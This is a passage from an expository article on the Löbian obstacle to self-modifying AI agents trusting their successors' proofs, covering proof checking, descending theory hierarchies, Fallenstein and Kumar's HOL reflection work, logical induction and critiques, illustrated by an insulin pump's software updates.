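So if A could prove the reflection principle for every action, T would prove every action safe, including the dose of fourteen units. A can prove the principle for a single action only if T already proves that action safe, in which case A could in principle have found the proof without B. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

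### Checking one proof or trusting all of them

Suppose instead that B sends A a finished proof that six units is safe. A checks the proof line by line, and if every step is valid, A has its own proof in T that six units is safe, without using any reflection principle. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes between accepting one particular judgement by another agent and affirming in advance that all its judgements will be correct. The first is easier, and it is all a regulator has to do when checking a certificate for the pump's dose limit, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle.

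An agent can use the same approach if the old proof checker stays in place and the agent's successors submit every proof to it. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. The system requires a proof that the new version will behave safely until the next replacement. It also compares the code to confirm that the new version leaves the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, unchanged.

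The people who verify this system need to show only once that its checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. They can do this in a stronger theory than the one the system uses. But the checker can never improve. If it had a flaw like the one in Lean's kernel, the rule against changing it would also prevent a repair.

Milawa, the verified proof checker written in Lisp, can be replaced by a new checker if someone proves that the old one could already prove every theorem the new one can. The new checker may accept much shorter proofs of those theorems. An agent could likewise require only that its successor be no less reliable than itself. This would avoid the obstacle by lowering the standard, because a proof that B is at least as reliable as A does not show that either is safe.

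### Theories that run down

Another response is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ with the extra axioms "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every statement P. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₃ can prove that a successor limited to T₂ will act safely. That successor can build one that uses T₁, which can build one that uses T₀, but the T₀ agent can't build another successor this way.

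Starting at T₁₀₀₀ only postpones the end. Later agents can also prove less, so a later pump might have to withhold a dose that the original could have proved safe. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied how to continue such sequences beyond every finite level, for example with a theory that combines all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. An agent with this combined theory could choose any finite level for its successor, but only finitely many successors could follow that one. The same is true of any higher starting point, because a descending sequence of such levels always ends after finitely many steps.

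Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that "tile", meaning each approves a successor much like itself, as tiles repeat a pattern. Weaver describes their two constructions as infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, without any agent's power of proof falling below a fixed level.

One way to build such a sequence is to make the length of the countdown depend on something nobody expects to find. Level 1 is the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, level 2 is the statement that Peano arithmetic with level 1 as an extra axiom is consistent, and so on. Now number all the possible proofs in set theory, and let Uₙ be Peano arithmetic with this axiom added:

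If the k-th proof in set theory is the first to reach a contradiction, then level k − n holds.

Uₙ can prove that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. If set theory contains no contradiction, Uₙ₊₁ is consistent because all its axioms are theorems of set theory. If the first contradiction is in proof number k, Uₙ₊₁ amounts to Peano arithmetic with level k − n − 1, and level k − n is the statement that this combination is consistent.

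Consistency is enough to guarantee that a proven claim such as "this program never gives more than ten units" is true. If the claim were false, a calculation would reveal the overdose, and a consistent theory cannot prove a claim that a calculation refutes. So if set theory is consistent, as mathematicians believe, the sequence of safe successors never has to end. But no agent in the sequence can prove that the sequence will never end, and each theory is still slightly weaker than the one before.

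The construction does not cover goals of the form "this will eventually happen", and trusting a successor more can be harmful for such goals. In the procrastination paradox, an agent must ensure that someone presses a button, no matter when. It can press the button itself or build a successor that acts only on a proof that someone will eventually press it. If the agent trusts all the successor's proofs, it concludes that building the successor is enough and does not press the button. The successor reasons in the same way, so nobody ever presses it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses both the paradox and the Löbian obstacle, notes that existing results cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any good enough action instead of looking for the best one.

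### A reflection principle in HOL

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction uses a parameter with no fixed value for the number of remaining steps. Fallenstein and Soares later described a related technique, model polymorphism, which Fallenstein and Kumar implemented in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic.

Fallenstein and Kumar use two copies of HOL. The inner copy is a mathematical description of the logic, and the outer copy is the logic in which they prove theorems about that description. Kumar and others had already proved that any statement provable in inner HOL is true in every model, meaning every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote about 1,800 lines of code that construct one particular model, in which each inner statement means the same as its outer counterpart. If a statement is provable in inner HOL, it is true in this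 model, so its outer counterpart is also true.

Their program can prove "if inner HOL proves P, then P" for almost any P, even a false one. This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the outer logic is stronger than inner HOL. It assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is an infinite size too large to reach by combining smaller sets with the usual operations. Proofs in inner HOL cannot use this assumption. If they could, the outer logic would need a second, larger inaccessible cardinal. In general, trusting proofs that assume n of these cardinals requires assuming n + 1.

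For a self-replacing system, this looks like the same countdown as before, but Fallenstein and Kumar found a way to keep the requirement the same for every version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and every later version it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Let C(t) be the assumption that t nested inaccessible cardinals exist. Each version installs a new version v only with a proof that

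for every t, C(t) → Safe(t, v)

To show that the original version v₀ also meets this requirement, the engineers first check directly that it behaves safely before any update, which is the case t = 0. For t + 1 updates, they may assume C(t + 1), which is one cardinal more than the proof about v assumed. The extra cardinal lets them conclude that the proof's result is true, so Safe(t, v) holds for any version v that v₀ would install. Installing v counts as one update, so v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates. The extra cardinal needed to trust the proof is offset by the update already used, and v can apply the same argument to its own successor.

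People still have to assume C(t) for every t to conclude that v₀ is safe however many updates follow. It would be enough to assume that a Mahlo cardinal exists, which is a still larger kind of infinity that set theorists often study. Many mathematicians would accept this assumption, but ordinary set theory cannot prove it. It is odd for the safety of a pump's software updates to depend on it, although the pump's own proofs would seldom need anything so strong.

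Fallenstein and Kumar left building an actual self-modifying system for later. In a review published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, an outside expert wrote that they seemed to have formalised a proof system in HOL without implementing a runnable checker there. The expert found it hard to predict how far the methods would go in practice. A reply to the review agreed and described Kumar's follow-on project as "slow going" because of difficulties with HOL itself.

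### Trust without certainty

The obstacle depends on the agent demanding proof. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, studies reasoners that use probabilities instead. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including unproved ones, and revises them as it computes longer. By definition, no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from its probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

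Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an algorithm comes to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > 0.95) ≥ 0.95

So even if the inductor now considers φ unlikely, it gives φ a probability of at least 95 per cent conditional on later being more than 95 per cent sure of it. This is a probabilistic counterpart of the reflection principle that A could not prove, and it covers conclusions the inductor later reaches without proof.

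A sentence like the one in Löb's argument could still cause trouble. Let φ be the sentence "my later self will give φ a probability below 0.5". If the inductor supposes that the later probability is exactly 0.5, then φ is false, so it gives φ a very low probability instead of 0.5. If it supposes only that the later probability is extremely close to 0.5, it gives φ a probability of about 0.5, because the later value might be on either side of 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the self-trust theorem therefore gives the inductor access to its later beliefs only with limited precision.

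This trust also has drawbacks. The theorem describes what happens in the long run and gives no date by which A could rely on it. It covers only the later beliefs of the same algorithm, so it would not apply to a successor with a different design. Small risks also add up over many replacements. To keep the total risk of a serious fault below 1 per cent over a billion replacements, the risk from each would have to be below about one in a hundred billion. Some defenders of proof-based agents argue that only formal proof could give that much confidence.

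Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not prove that such agents would approve successors like themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. It studies several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have judged best before making its observations.

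Another approach is to change the logic of belief itself. Game theorists and computer scientists often model agents with logics in which whatever an agent knows is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics become inconsistent when the agent can also consider sentences about its own knowledge. If □P is read as "the agent knows P", the assumption that whatever the agent knows is true becomes the reflection principle for every P, and by Löb's argument the agent then knows everything. Logics of belief allow false beliefs but often assume that an agent never believes a contradiction, which is enough to make them inconsistent in the same way. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency and are still meant to describe human-like knowledge and belief.

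### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Some critics think the Löbian obstacle has little to do with real software. Programmers regularly prove facts about programs, even though no method can do so for every program. An agent could demand a safety proof with each proposed change and reject the few safe changes that lack one. Defenders reply that this rule is what led to the obstacle. The obstacle arises when the changed program will also accept further changes based on proofs, even if each of those changes would be easy to prove safe.

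Bill Hibbard raises a different objection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). An agent's proofs about its environment depend on assumptions about how likely different environments are and how reliable its memory is. Because these assumptions are arbitrary, he holds that the proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Proofs in pure mathematics don't have this weakness. He is right that a proof about the pump cannot be more certain than the model of the patient. But that is a reason to doubt any claim about the patient, and A would still have to decide whether to trust B's reasoning from the model.

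The engineers who build such systems trust a checker because its code is short, experts have read it, independent versions agree and people have tried hard to break it, whereas A would need a proof. They may also have a correctness proof in a stronger theory, but they believe that theory's axioms for reasons other than proof. None of this conflicts with Löb's theorem, which only limits what T can prove about itself. An agent that could weigh evidence as these engineers do might accept a successor on similar grounds. MIRI also thinks real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defends the proof-based agent as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

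Confidence of this kind is strongest for a checker that rarely changes. Years of use and attack are much weaker evidence if each successor brings a new checker and a stronger proof search that could exploit it. Some alignment researchers therefore prefer that the part of a system governing its modification stay fixed while the rest becomes more capable. The pump's manufacturer could do this by requiring every update to pass a checker that is kept outside the pump and that only people may change. That checker could handle thousands of updates a day, but someone would still have to review each change to the checker.
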